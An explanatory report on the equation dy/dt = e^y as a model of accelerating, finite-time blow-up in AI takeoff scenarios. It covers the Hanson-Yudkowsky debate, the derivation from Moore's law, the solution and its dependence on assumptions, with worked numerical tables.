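# The equation dy/dt = e^y and finite-time blow-up in models of AI takeoff

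## What kind of growth is at issue, and what does a reader need to know first?

The differential equation dy/dt = e^y describes a quantity whose growth speeds up so sharply as it gets larger that it passes every finite level before some fixed date. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence use it as a simple model of a technology that speeds up its own designers. The model starts from the popular form of Moore's law, in which computers double in speed about every eighteen months. While that trend held, the designers were humans, whose brains run at a constant speed. The model describes how the doubling time would change if the designers were instead programs running on the newest computers.

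Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has put the naive answer in a few lines. According to Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the first doubling takes eighteen months as before. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of work take them nine months by the calendar, and the eighteen after that take four and a half. These intervals add up to 36 months, and infinitely many doublings fit inside them. After ten doublings the machines run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about one day of the 36 months remains. (The sum assumes that the designers move to faster machines only when a doubling is complete. If they get the benefit continuously, the 36 months shrink to about 26.)

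### One savings account, three rules

A rate of change is the amount a quantity gains per unit of time at a given moment. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, explains the idea with $100,000 of bonds at 5 percent interest, whose owner reinvests 80 percent of the interest and spends the rest. A savings account works the same way. Each year the balance y grows by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 of itself:

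dy/dt = 0.04y, with y = $100,000 at t = 0.

A differential equation gives the rate of change of a quantity, in this case in terms of the quantity itself. If a bank account earns 4% interest, credited continuously, its balance grows at a rate of $4,000 a year when it is $100,000 and $8,000 a year when it is $200,000. The equation applies to every account with these terms, and the initial condition, here a starting balance of $100,000, specifies one of them. Solving the equation means finding the balance at every date, which is y = $100,000 × e^(0.04t) after t years, or $149,182 after ten years. If the bank credited the interest once a year instead, the balance after ten years would be $148,024.

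If the account starts with the same balance but the owner spends all the interest and adds a flat $4,000 a year from wages, then dy/dt = 4,000 and the balance grows in a straight line. If the bank instead raises the effective growth rate in proportion to the balance, paying 4 percent at $100,000, 8 percent at $200,000 and 16 percent at $400,000, then dy/dt = 0.04y × (y/100,000), and the solution is y = $100,000/(1 − 0.04t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 25 years. Growth of this form, a constant divided by the time remaining (or by a power of it), is called hyperbolic.

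All three accounts open with $100,000 and an income of $4,000 a year. They reach higher balances after the following numbers of years:

| Balance | Flat deposits (linear) | Fixed rate (exponential) | Rate rises with balance (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 25 | 17.3 | 12.5 |
| $400,000 | 75 | 34.7 | 18.8 |
| $800,000 | 175 | 52.0 | 21.9 |
| $1,600,000 | 375 | 69.3 | 23.4 |
| $102,400,000 | 25,575 | 173.3 | 24.98 |

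The three kinds of growth differ in their doubling times. Under linear growth, the doubling times lengthen from 25 years to 50 and then 100. Under exponential growth, they stay at 17.3 years. Under hyperbolic growth, each is half the one before, going from 12.5 years to 6.25 and then a little over 3, as in the example of the computer designers. By the last row, the hyperbolic account has nine days left of its 25 years.

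Early on, the difference is hard to see. After one year the balances are $104,000, $104,081 and $104,167. If the statements were slightly smudged, it would be hard to work out the bank's rule from a year of them. Forecasting a technology from a short stretch of data is hard for the same reason.

Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential because its percentage rate rises without limit. If the rate instead climbs from 4 percent to 40 and stays there, the result is an ordinary exponential, only a steeper one. A rate that rises without limit is still not enough to make a quantity infinite in finite time, a point that Ord (2026) makes against much recent modelling of AI progress in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In one of Ord's examples, a quantity grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in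 the third. If the pattern continues, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, yet the quantity is finite on every date.

A fourth bank shows how this can happen. Its interest rate rises smoothly by four percentage points each time the balance doubles, from 4 percent at $100,000 to 8 percent at $200,000 and 12 percent at $400,000. The first four doublings take about 12, 7, 5 and 3.9 years, and the thousandth takes less than a week. But the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the balance never reaches infinity, even though it is slightly ahead of the hyperbolic account for the first dozen years. Growth reaches infinity by a finite date exactly when the doubling times add up to a finite span, and whether a feedback law meets this condition can be tested exactly with one integral.

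### What "singularity" means

In mathematical terms, the hyperbolic account has a singularity at 25 years. The graph of the balance has a vertical asymptote there, a line that the curve gets ever closer to as it rises but never touches. This report is about singularities of this kind, also called finite-time blow-up, in which a solution exceeds every finite level before some finite date.

Futurists use the word "singularity" for other things. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the term into use in 1983. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. *An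 overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) counts nine meanings in the literature, from accelerating change to the inflexion point at which progress starts to slow down. The introductory site AISafety.info reports that people who work on AI alignment have largely stopped using the term.

A 2007 essay by Yudkowsky for MIRI sorts most of these ideas into three schools. The first, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology follows smooth accelerating curves, so we can predict when new technologies will arrive. The second, Vinge's, holds that nobody can foresee a world run by minds smarter than any forecaster. The third expects minds to improve themselves in a runaway loop. In their strong forms, the schools contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law by calendar date to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines,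 assumes both that such a future is predictable and that the new engineers would work no faster than the old ones. The puzzle about chip designers who run on their own chips drops the second assumption but keeps the smooth curve.

A singularity in the futurist's sense can occur without one in the mathematician's sense, and vice versa. Sandberg describes a case in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly. The machines pass the human level and keep improving, but there is no asymptote. Ord gives an example of the reverse. If we measure an AI system by the average time it works before making a mistake, that number goes to infinity when the system becomes perfectly reliable at its task. The measure then has a mathematical singularity, even though the only change is that a program no longer gets a certain kind of problem wrong. Sandberg thinks the shared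 word has done damage, because some readers take any talk of a technological singularity as a claim about infinite quantities and dismiss it as unphysical.

### The intelligence explosion and takeoff

The idea behind all the self-improvement models is older than the equation. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations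 of the passage, including Yudkowsky's, often omit this condition.

Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the year 2000, but no one did. AI has since begun to help improve AI, with humans still involved. Ord lists AI systems that help write the code for new AI systems and one that found a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers.

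Good's argument contains no equation and little about pace. A series of machines, each better than the last, could improve rapidly without limit or approach a limit in ever smaller steps. Good's argument also concerns smarter designers, whereas the computer puzzle concerns faster ones. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the second idea a "speed explosion" and points out that either could happen without the other. Together they would reinforce each other. If machines needed two years of their own working time to build successors twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and could repeat this indefinitely, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four calendar years.

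Yudkowsky regards the speed version as the less interesting half. A chimpanzee given a hundred years will not do what a human does in ninety-five, so a model in which minds only get faster leaves out the harder question of what better minds would do. The model's advantage is that speed has an obvious unit. It is clear what it means to do a year's work in six months, but there is no agreed scale for saying that one mind is 10 percent more intelligent than another.

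"Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and most disputes about it concern how fast it would be. A hard takeoff is quick and sudden, and a soft one is gradual. AISafety.info notes that people also contrast fast with slow and continuous with discontinuous, and these pairs do not correspond exactly. The hyperbolic savings account grows continuously, since the balance never jumps, but most of its doublings still happen in the last few months. For the same reason, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano can predict a "slow takeoff" that ends in hyperbolic growth, because a slow takeoff in Christiano's usage may become very fast later.

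### The infinity at the end

Modellers who use these equations generally do not expect anything to become infinite. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky says that known physics rules out infinite computation in finite time, and calls the scenario of engineers living on their own chips "not the tiniest bit realistic". Chalmers also expects physical law to stop the process, though perhaps only at a level far above human capacity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. Sandberg puts "infinite progress" last on his list of nine meanings and remarks that few if any people find it plausible. The possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the final moments of a collapsing universe.

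A model can describe growth well for a while even if its central prediction, infinity in finite time, is false. Ord compares hyperbolic growth with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well although some limit, such as overcrowding, later slows it. A hyperbola could likewise fit AI progress across many orders of magnitude before it stops applying. Sandberg cites growth economists who reject any account of knowledge that yields infinite knowledge in finite time. In the family of equations they study, only exponential growth meets all their requirements. Sandberg replies that they are asking a simplified model to hold for all time, which no one asks of other models.

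Yudkowsky himself makes a weaker claim for the puzzle. One might reject the 36 months, and even the hyperbolic shape, and still conclude that research ought to go substantially faster once researchers can use its results to speed themselves up. That seems the safer conclusion, since it can hold even if the assumed curve is quite inaccurate.

Anyone who wants more than this from a blow-up model has to say where it stops applying. Suppose the generous bank stops honoring its terms once the balance has grown a thousandfold. The customer then has $100 million about nine days before the 25 years are up. If the bank stops at a millionfold instead, the customer has $100 billion thirteen minutes before the end, so a final balance a thousand times larger moves the date by only about nine days. If the feedback law is accurate until it breaks, the model therefore predicts the date of the upheaval precisely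 but gives almost no information about how far it goes.

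## How does an exponential trend become dy/dt = e^y?

The equation came out of a debate that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky began in November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, which they nicknamed "foom". Hanson opened with an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team first showed the public a computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson asked why an AI that improves itself should take over anything when using tools to improve tools had taken Engelbart no further than that. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013)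 collects the exchange.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, so he needed a way to tell a weak loop from a strong one. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, posted on 5 December 2008, he tried to provide one, using bonds and then computer chips as examples.

### One bond or many

In the parable, a friend earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After a lecture on compound interest, the friend buys a ten-year bond for $10,000, which pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. Total earnings after t years were $100,000 × t and are now $100,500 × t, so they still grow linearly. The friend is nevertheless satisfied that this is recursion, because some of the money earned has gone to increase the power to earn.

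The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. This bends the line slightly, because income from bonds now rises by $5 each year. Yudkowsky still does not count it as a strong feedback loop, and proposes a test. Suppose the friend unexpectedly receives $10,000. Someone who buys one $100 bond a year regardless will spend the windfall, and later earnings will be unchanged. Someone who invests half of any money received will put $5,000 into bonds. At 5 percent these pay $250 a year, half of which goes into more bonds, and so on. In the second case, an increase in accumulated earnings raises the rate of earning and keeps raising it. An investor who puts away a tenth of a percent of all income also passes the test, but the feedback is so weak that any stronger process would soon overtake it.

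A steady income means dy/dt = A, so total earnings are y = At. If the coupons are reinvested, earnings follow the savings account's equation, dy/dt = Ay, and grow as the exponential y = e^(At), leaving out constants. This change is an instance of a general rule that Yudkowsky calls "recursification", which replaces a curve y = F(t), where progress depends on the date, with dy/dt = F(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress so far. A compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that optimizes its own code does not qualify, because it makes itself faster once and repeating the process gives no further speedup.

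For the bonds, the rule is more of a mnemonic than a derivation. The A in y = At is an income of $100,000 a year, while the A in dy/dt = Ay is a rate of return, such as 4 percent a year, which can't be calculated from the income. The new growth law comes from the terms of the bonds and the habits of their owner. Computer chips are a better example because, given some assumptions, the old curve does determine the new equation.

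### Two clocks

Start with Moore's law as human engineers have experienced it:

s = R(t) = e^t

Here s is the speed of computers relative to their starting speed, t is calendar time, and R is the research curve, which gives computer speed as a function of time spent on research. Writing the law as e^t, with no other constants, requires measuring time in units of about 26 months, because that is how long a quantity that doubles every 18 months takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.718).

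Now suppose that the engineers are uploads, programs that reproduce human minds, and that they run on the chips their own factories make. When chips are four times as fast as at the start, an upload does four months of thinking in one calendar month. Two clocks then run at different rates. One keeps calendar time, which Yudkowsky calls sidereal time, after the stars. The other keeps subjective time, written y, the total working time that the researchers have lived through. The equation follows in four steps:

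1. Human engineers live through one year per calendar year, so for them y = t. The law s = e^t therefore fits their history exactly as well if we write it as s = R(y) = e^y.
2. Assume that the version with y still holds when the two clocks separate. A doubling then takes 18 months of work, however long or short that is by the calendar.
3. Uploads on chips of speed s live through s years per calendar year, so dy/dt = s.
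4. Substituting e^y for s gives dy/dt = e^y.

At the switch, y is 0, so s = e^0 = 1 and the uploads begin at human speed. Yudkowsky gives the solution as y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity at the finite date C.

The risky step is step 2, since step 3 is hardly more than a definition. Without step 2, Moore's law follows the calendar no matter what the engineers do, and dy/dt = e^t. Subjective time still grows exponentially because the uploads run on ever faster machines, but it doesn't become infinite in finite time, and chip speed still doubles every 18 months. After ten doublings, the uploads would run 1,024 times as fast as humans. They would then spend more than 1,500 subjective years working on the next doubling, compared with a year and a half on the first.

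Data on past chips cannot show whether Moore's law is exponential in calendar time or in engineers' working time, because every chip engineer so far has had a brain that runs at a constant speed. Yudkowsky states the calendar version as the hypothesis that Moore's law is exponential in the number of times Mars has gone round the Sun, which fits the data equally well. The reason to prefer working time is that engineers' work, unlike the orbit of Mars, causes chips to improve.

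That seems a good argument against using calendar time, but other things were growing besides working time. One commenter on the post wondered how much of Moore's law came from hiring, since the semiconductor industry had drawn in more and more researchers over fifty years. If hiring mattered, each doubling took more hours of work than the last, and chip speed is not exponential in total hours worked. Yudkowsky's set-up can accommodate this because it uploads everybody. R keeps the same form as long as the uploaded workforce and the market for chips keep growing at the old rate per subjective year. A fixed team of uploaded engineers, with no new colleagues to help, would find each doubling harder than the last.

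### What has to speed up

Uploading only the engineers would not be enough, because other people buy the products and finance the factories, so the post moves the rest of humanity onto the chips too. It also assumes that chips are not yet close to any physical limit and that robotics improves along the same curve, so that the engineers can see and handle things as fast as they think. Yudkowsky describes the model as taking today's economy "in a fully naive fashion" and running it on the computers it produces.

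The argument also assumes that faster chips mean faster uploads, which was not a safe assumption even in 2008. Commenters pointed out that Moore's law originally described the number of transistors, not speed, and Yudkowsky acknowledged in the discussion that single processors had stopped getting faster. The post's answer is that the human brain already works in parallel. A machine with more processors could run an upload faster by dividing it among them, as long as the upload can be divided further.

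If the slowest part of research is handling and measuring physical things, Yudkowsky would use a different research curve, R_sm, for sensors and manipulators, and write dy/dt = R_sm(y), where y is the time spent using them. The equation keeps its form only because the manipulators are themselves a product that gets faster. Other inputs may not speed up. One commenter noted that chip factories are enormously expensive and that Intel depends on the rest of the world economy, so faster design work would help only up to a limit. If each doubling required one month of physical work that could not be sped up, the doubling time would fall from around eighteen months and level off near one month, and growth would then be a very steep exponential.

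One version of the loop now widely discussed leaves out the factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that take over AI research while the hardware stays the same, so all the acceleration must come from better software. This removes the slowest physical step, but it also means the research curve R can no longer be Moore's law, whose long record made that choice seem natural.

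Recursification works on any curve, so Moore's law has to continue only for the equation to be dy/dt = e^y in particular. If R(t) is the progress one expects from human engineers over the coming centuries, dy/dt = R(y) gives the calendar history of their uploaded counterparts, who would experience a decade of chip stagnation as a decade of subjective time. Yudkowsky gave two other examples in the comments, in which y = t² becomes dy/dt = y² and y = log t becomes dy/dt = log y.

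Yudkowsky's further claim, that with "sublinear returns" the recursified version will be slower than the original, is wrong as stated. If uploads start at human speed and their chips never get worse, then by any date they will have done at least as much work as human engineers would have, so their chips will be at least as good. For example, if human engineers' chips improved as the square root of time, the uploads' chips would improve in proportion to time. Yudkowsky may have meant slower than an exponential, which is true in this example. The uploads could fall behind at first if early hardware ran them more slowly than a brain, but the equation excludes this case by starting at s = 1.

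### Intel with the wrong computers

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter in the debate, had objected that Moore's law must already be recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky answered by applying the money-from-the-sky test to Intel. He imagined Intel's engineers having to do all their work on computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018 in sealed black boxes, so that they could run programs on them but not learn how they worked. He guessed that neither change would matter much, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. The next doubling might take nineteen months with the old computers and seventeen with the new ones, instead of eighteen. Intel presumably spent far less on computing power than on salaries and factories.

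The same test gives a very different result for uploads. If they received chips from six doublings ahead, but none of the knowledge that went into making them, their research would go 2^6 = 64 times as fast by the calendar. The uploads themselves might notice only that the outside world had slowed down. Their next doubling would take less than nine days, and after 51 days their own designs would catch up with the chips they had received. Without those chips, the same six doublings would have taken a little over two years.

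Ten years of Moore's law, at 18 months per doubling, multiplies computing power by about a hundred, so the increase in the Intel case is slightly larger than in the upload case. If research speed is proportional to computer speed raised to some power a, then Yudkowsky's guess of seventeen months corresponds to an a of about 0.01, while a is 1 for the uploads.

Yudkowsky had not worked at Intel and invited correction from anyone who had. A commenter called Jed, whom Hanson later identified as the chip expert Jed Harris, corrected him. Jed had run the AI lab in Intel's process engineering area for two years and thought that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. A chip's speed is limited by its critical paths, the slowest routes that signals take through it. Engineers find these paths by simulating the physics of the chip, and a better simulation lets them design closer to the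 limit. Jed also recalled a colleague who had worked out how to watch a chip in operation with an electron microscope and written much of the software for it. The tool revealed the source of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose.

Yudkowsky had suggested that engineers stuck with old computers would buy more of them and link them together. Jed replied that Intel generally could not do this, because programs that run well on many processors are hard to write and even harder to change.

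When Yudkowsky asked for an estimate, Jed guessed that computers from ten years in the future would let Intel complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. That doesn't mean Moore's law would run hundreds of times faster, because the number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and improving the process takes a lot of physical experimentation. Jed had never designed a process and assumed, "very conservatively", that better computers would not speed up process development at all. On that assumption, Intel would have little reason to redesign much the same chip hundreds of times as often, and would probably try more radical designs instead. If process development did keep pace with computing power, Jed expected a steeper curve.

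Yudkowsky admitted he had had "no idea" that Intel relied so heavily on physics simulations. Jed's account makes the estimate of one month either way look too low, at least for design. How much too low it is for the whole trend depends on the process work, on which Jed declined to give a firm opinion. Tyler objected separately that taking new machines away from Intel alone understates how much the industry depends on them, because Intel's chips also help the people who write Intel's software tools and design the other parts of its computers.

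### If the computers were already helping

Jed's objection also affects the derivation of dy/dt = e^y. Human engineers' computers kept getting faster relative to them, so a simulation that once took a week came to take an hour. Uploaded engineers would lose that advantage because their minds would speed up along with their tools, and a given simulation would always seem to them to take the same time. If faster tools helped chips keep doubling, eighteen months of uploaded work would no longer produce a doubling, and e^y overstates the uploads' progress. The equation therefore implicitly relies on Yudkowsky's low estimate for Intel.

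A small extension of the model gives an idea of the size of the error. Let the speed of research be (engineers' speed)^(1−a) × (computers' speed)^a, so that research goes twice as fast if both speeds double. Human engineers have a constant speed of 1. Accumulated research E then grows at the rate s^a, and if s = e^t, this makes E equal to e^(at)/a. The research curve that fits the historical record is therefore s = (aE)^(1/a), a power law in place of an exponential. For uploads both speeds equal s, so

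dE/dt = s = (aE)^(1/a).

The solution to this equation reaches infinity 1/(1 − a) time units after the switch, or 26/(1 − a) months. Yudkowsky's a of 0.01 barely changes the date. If a is one half, the 26 months become 52, and if it is 0.9, they become more than 21 years. When a is 1, there is no blow-up, because research depends only on the computers. Faster engineers then make no difference, and chips go on doubling every 18 months. For any a below 1, the solution still blows up in finite time, but predicting the date from Moore's law also requires knowing how much of Moore's law the computers were responsible for.

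### Hanson's objections

In the comments, Hanson first objected to the word "recursive". If it meant accelerating growth, he argued, somebody had to show that sped-up researchers studying how to speed up would be recursive. If it meant a loop of factors that each help the next grow, such loops are common and many do not accelerate. Yudkowsky answered that the word meant neither, and that "adding a recursion" was the step from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y).

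Hanson thought this made recursion a matter of yes or no, which left it unclear how Engelbart could have been "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky replied by returning to the bond analogy. Engelbart had used scientific skill to produce computer tools, but the tools added little further skill, so there was little to reinvest. For Intel, Yudkowsky thought the useful question was whether much more or much less computing power would change its progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson asked where to draw the line between the two, and doubted that a definition from a very simple model would carry over to realistic ones. In a model with a single loop, the exponent a can describe the strength of the feedback. In a model with dozens of factors, each factor's effect on each of the others has its own exponent, so no single number is enough.

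The more serious objection was that the equation leaves too much out. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said that it lacked the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models. He returned to the point in his summary of the debate, recorded in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He argued that in a real economy many things grow together and speed one another up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors that help each other, and ignores diminishing returns and everything else, can get growth to infinity on paper. For a real takeoff, the feedback between them would have to be much stronger than everything that damps it. Hanson added that companies like Intel trade off their workers' speed against salary and experience, so a model in which only speed counts "misses an awful lot".

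The objection about diminishing returns seems only partly fair to this equation. The research curve comes from the actual history of chips, so it already includes the growing difficulty of improving them, except where extra hiring hid it. The other omissions are harder to excuse, because the exponential growth Hanson describes came from many inputs combined, and the model assumes they all speed up.

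Yudkowsky defended the chip model by comparing it with Hanson's own. Hanson had earlier modelled the growth of an economy whose workers are emulations of human brains. In Yudkowsky's later summary, that economy's output ends up doubling every few months. Yudkowsky argued that both models describe a world nobody has seen and lead to conclusions most economists would dismiss, and that the chip model has simpler mathematics. Hanson replied that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of growth and were the best judges. Yudkowsky doubted this because all their experience was with economies of human beings.

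Yudkowsky never offered the scenario as a forecast, and the post lists several things it ignores. As computing gets cheaper, the uploads could make more copies of their researchers, an effect Hanson liked to analyze. A company might pay extra for researchers who ran twice as fast. Someone would also try to make the uploads more intelligent, and those uploads would then alter themselves. A model of speed alone leaves out this question of better minds. The post also does not explain how a whole civilization came to be living on its chips. Including most of these factors would make progress faster than the equation predicts, though the ones Hanson had in mind would make it slower.

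A few days later Yudkowsky reduced the idea to a slogan short enough for a T-shirt: if computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, "what happens if computers are doing the research?" The slogan served as a check, since an argument that still makes sense at that length probably does not need all its details to be true at once. Yudkowsky would not have found the slogan convincing on its own.

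## What does the solution of dy/dt = e^y look like?

Many differential equations have no solution that anyone can write down in ordinary functions, but this one takes four lines. The method, separation of variables, puts everything that involves y on one side and everything that involves t on the other:

1. Divide by e^y and multiply by dt: e^(−y) dy = dt.
2. Integrate both sides: −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant.
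3. Change the signs: e^(−y) = C − t.
4. Take logarithms: y = −ln(C − t).

Yudkowsky gives this result in *Sustained Strong Recursion* without a value for C, but the starting point determines it. If y = y0 at t = 0, then line 3 gives C = e^(−y0). The uploads start with no subjective time elapsed, so y0 = 0 and C = 1. As t approaches C, C − t shrinks to zero and its logarithm falls without limit, so y rises without limit.

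### A logarithm and a hyperbola

The speed of the computers, s = e^y, follows a more familiar curve. By the chain rule, s changes at the rate e^y × dy/dt. Both factors equal s, so

ds/dt = s², with the solution s = 1/(C − t).

The speed s grows like a savings account whose interest rate rises in proportion to the balance. The logarithmic curve for y and the hyperbola for s describe the same process. The work the uploads get done is their speed added up over time, so the increase in y is the area under the hyperbola. The area from t = 0 to the asymptote is infinite, even though the strip is only C wide.

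The roboticist Hans Moravec published the equation and its solution nine years before Yudkowsky's post. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to "world knowledge" W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = e^W, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. With t = 0 set at the blow-up, the solution is W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t. The equation is the same as Yudkowsky's, except that W measures knowledge and y measures working time.

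The process looks more dramatic in a plot of s than in a plot of y, but it ends at the same time in both. Each time the remaining time halves, s doubles, while y rises by only a fixed amount. If a quantity grows past every bound by some date, so does its logarithm, as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In Ord's table of growth laws, the solution of dy/dt = e^y lags behind every hyperbola and catches up only "at the final instant".

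### The solution in years

To put calendar units back, write Moore's law as s = e^(ky), where y is in years and k = ln 2/1.5, or about 0.46 per year. Speed then doubles with every 1.5 years of work. The equation and its solution become

dy/dt = e^(ky), y = −(1/k) ln(1 − kt), s = 1/(1 − kt).

The blow-up comes at t = 1/k, which is 2.16 years, or about 26 months. Speed reaches 2^n after 1.5n subjective years, when 2.16 × (1 − 2^(−n)) calendar years have passed since the switch.

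| Speed (human = 1) | Subjective years worked | Calendar years since the switch | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 26 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.08 | 13 months |
| 4 | 3 | 1.62 | 6.5 months |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1.89 | 3.2 months |
| 32 | 7.5 | 2.10 | 25 days |
| 1,024 | 15 | 2.162 | 18.5 hours |
| 1,048,576 | 30 | 2.164 | 65 seconds |
| about 1.07 billion | 45 | 2.164 | 0.06 seconds |

At the switch, the speed of the chips is still growing at exactly the rate that Moore's law would give. Six months later it is 1.30, where human engineers would have reached 1.26, and after a year it is 1.86 instead of 1.59. Moravec remarked that the curve at about this stage "might be mistaken for exponential".

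The total in the subjective-years column grows surprisingly slowly. One second before the end, the uploads have worked for only about 39 years, though their machine is running about 68 million times as fast as a brain. Each tenfold cut in the remaining time adds the same amount, a little under five years, so a billionth of a second before the end the total is only about 84 years. One Planck time before the end (about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds, the scale at which physicists expect their present theories to fail), it is about 255 years. The total becomes infinite at the end, so all the remaining subjective years would have to fit into that last Planck time.

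So y has no bound, yet it is modest at any moment one could hope to observe. A graph of y can easily hide the singularity. If the 26 months are spread across a chart 1,000 pixels wide, the curve is at about 15 years when it enters the last column of pixels, and a reader could think it ends there. On a chart of s with the same width, the curve would be at 1,000 at that point and would look nearly vertical. A forecaster tracking a measure that behaves like y, such as years of progress, could therefore see nothing unusual until very late, shortly before the blow-up.

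The table also makes the literal infinity less important. If the model failed when computers reached a million times human speed, the uploads would have done 30 years of research, not an unlimited amount. That is a lot for 26 months, but it is an amount of progress we can reason about.

### Why 26 months and not 36

The total of 36 months (18, then 9, then 4.5, and so on) holds if the uploads change machines only when a doubling is complete. (Ray Solomonoff's 1985 series, which begins with two years, halves in the same way.) Under the differential equation, the uploads benefit from each improvement as it arrives. Six subjective months into the first doubling they are running 1.26 times as fast, and they finish it in 13 calendar months instead of 18. Each later doubling, and therefore the total, also takes 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, times as long as it would with stepwise upgrades.

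The size of the delay depends on how often the uploads upgrade:

- after every 3 years of work, the total is 48 months;
- after every 18 months of work, 36 months;
- after every 9 months of work, 30.7 months;
- after every month of work, 26.5 months.

Numerical analysts know this effect well, because their simplest method for solving a differential equation also holds the rate of change fixed during each step. *A Priori Adaptive Numerical Methods for Estimating Blow-up Times of Autonomous ODEs* (Hoel and Meo, 2026) shows that when the rate rises with the quantity, the stepwise solution never gets ahead of the true one. In the upload story, the stepwise solution always lags behind the true one.

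The delay also depends on which quantity moves in steps. Suppose chip speed, s, rises linearly during each step, at the rate that held when the step began. Then the first doubling takes 26 months, the next takes 13, and the total is 52. A formula in *The Fujita exponent for finite difference approximations* (2024) covers this case for steps of any size, and it makes the blow-up late by the same percentage that s rises in one step. Steps of 100 percent double the wait, and steps of 10 percent lengthen it to 28.6 months. The equations for y and s are equivalent, but their crude stepwise versions are not, so a date from such a model means little without the rule for upgrades.

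### A date that depends on the start

The blow-up date for dy/dt = e^(ky) depends on the starting speed. If the uploads begin at speed s0, blow-up occurs 2.16/s0 years after the switch, so halving the starting speed doubles the wait. The figure of 26 months assumes s0 = 1.

The blow-up comes earliest if uploads take over from human engineers exactly when the two work at equal speed, which is the case that Yudkowsky's equation assumes. Suppose chips can at first run an upload only at half human speed. If uploads take over immediately, the blow-up is 4.33 years away. If human engineers first work for another 18 months, until chip speed has doubled, the total wait is 1.5 + 2.16 = 3.66 years. Waiting longer still, until uploads can start at twice human speed, delays the blow-up again.

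Mathematicians call a singularity of this kind movable. *Movable algebraic singularities of second-order ordinary differential equations* (Filipuk and Halburd, 2008) defines a singularity as movable if its location varies with the initial condition, and fixed if it does not. Fixed singularities occur where the equation itself is undefined. For example, dy/dt = 1/(3 − t) divides by zero at t = 3, and its solutions blow up there whatever the starting value. Equations that leave t out, which mathematicians call autonomous, can have only movable singularities. Linear equations have no movable singularities, so a savings account with a constant interest rate can never produce one.

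The distinction matters because one curve can satisfy both kinds of equation. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky also wrote the solution's rate of growth as dy/dt = 1/(C − t). If C is a fixed calendar date, that equation and dy/dt = e^y produce the same history as long as nobody interferes. But if the uploads start with the knowledge that 18 months of research would have produced, as in the money-from-the-sky test, the wait falls from 26 months to 13 under the feedback law, while the blow-up date doesn't change under the calendar law.

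*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a preprint that takes ds/dt = s² as a starting point for modelling an "AI singularity", stresses that small initial differences may lead to dramatically different futures. Suppose one of two upload civilizations starts 1 percent faster than the other. When it reaches infinity, the slower one is running at only 101 times human speed, but it also reaches infinity about eight days later. Whether the gap matters depends on what the leader can do in those eight days, which the equation does not describe.

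### What happens after the date

The formula for s still produces numbers after the blow-up. For example, it gives a speed of −6.4 two and a half years after the switch. That value lies on the other branch of the hyperbola, which has no meaning here because s = e^y is positive for every real y. The formula for y fails because a negative number has no real logarithm. To reach the other branch, s would have to jump from plus infinity to minus infinity, and the differential equation contains no rule for such a jump. The solution therefore exists only before C, and the model makes no prediction about what happens afterwards, not even that something infinite is then present.

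Chemists have long used the same equation despite its blow-up. In the theory of thermal explosions, which dates from the 1930s, it describes a reactive gas that heats itself and loses no heat to its surroundings, with y as a rescaled temperature. The solution blows up at the time of ignition. The temperature of a real gas stays finite because the fuel burns up, but the equation leaves out fuel consumption since it hardly matters before ignition.

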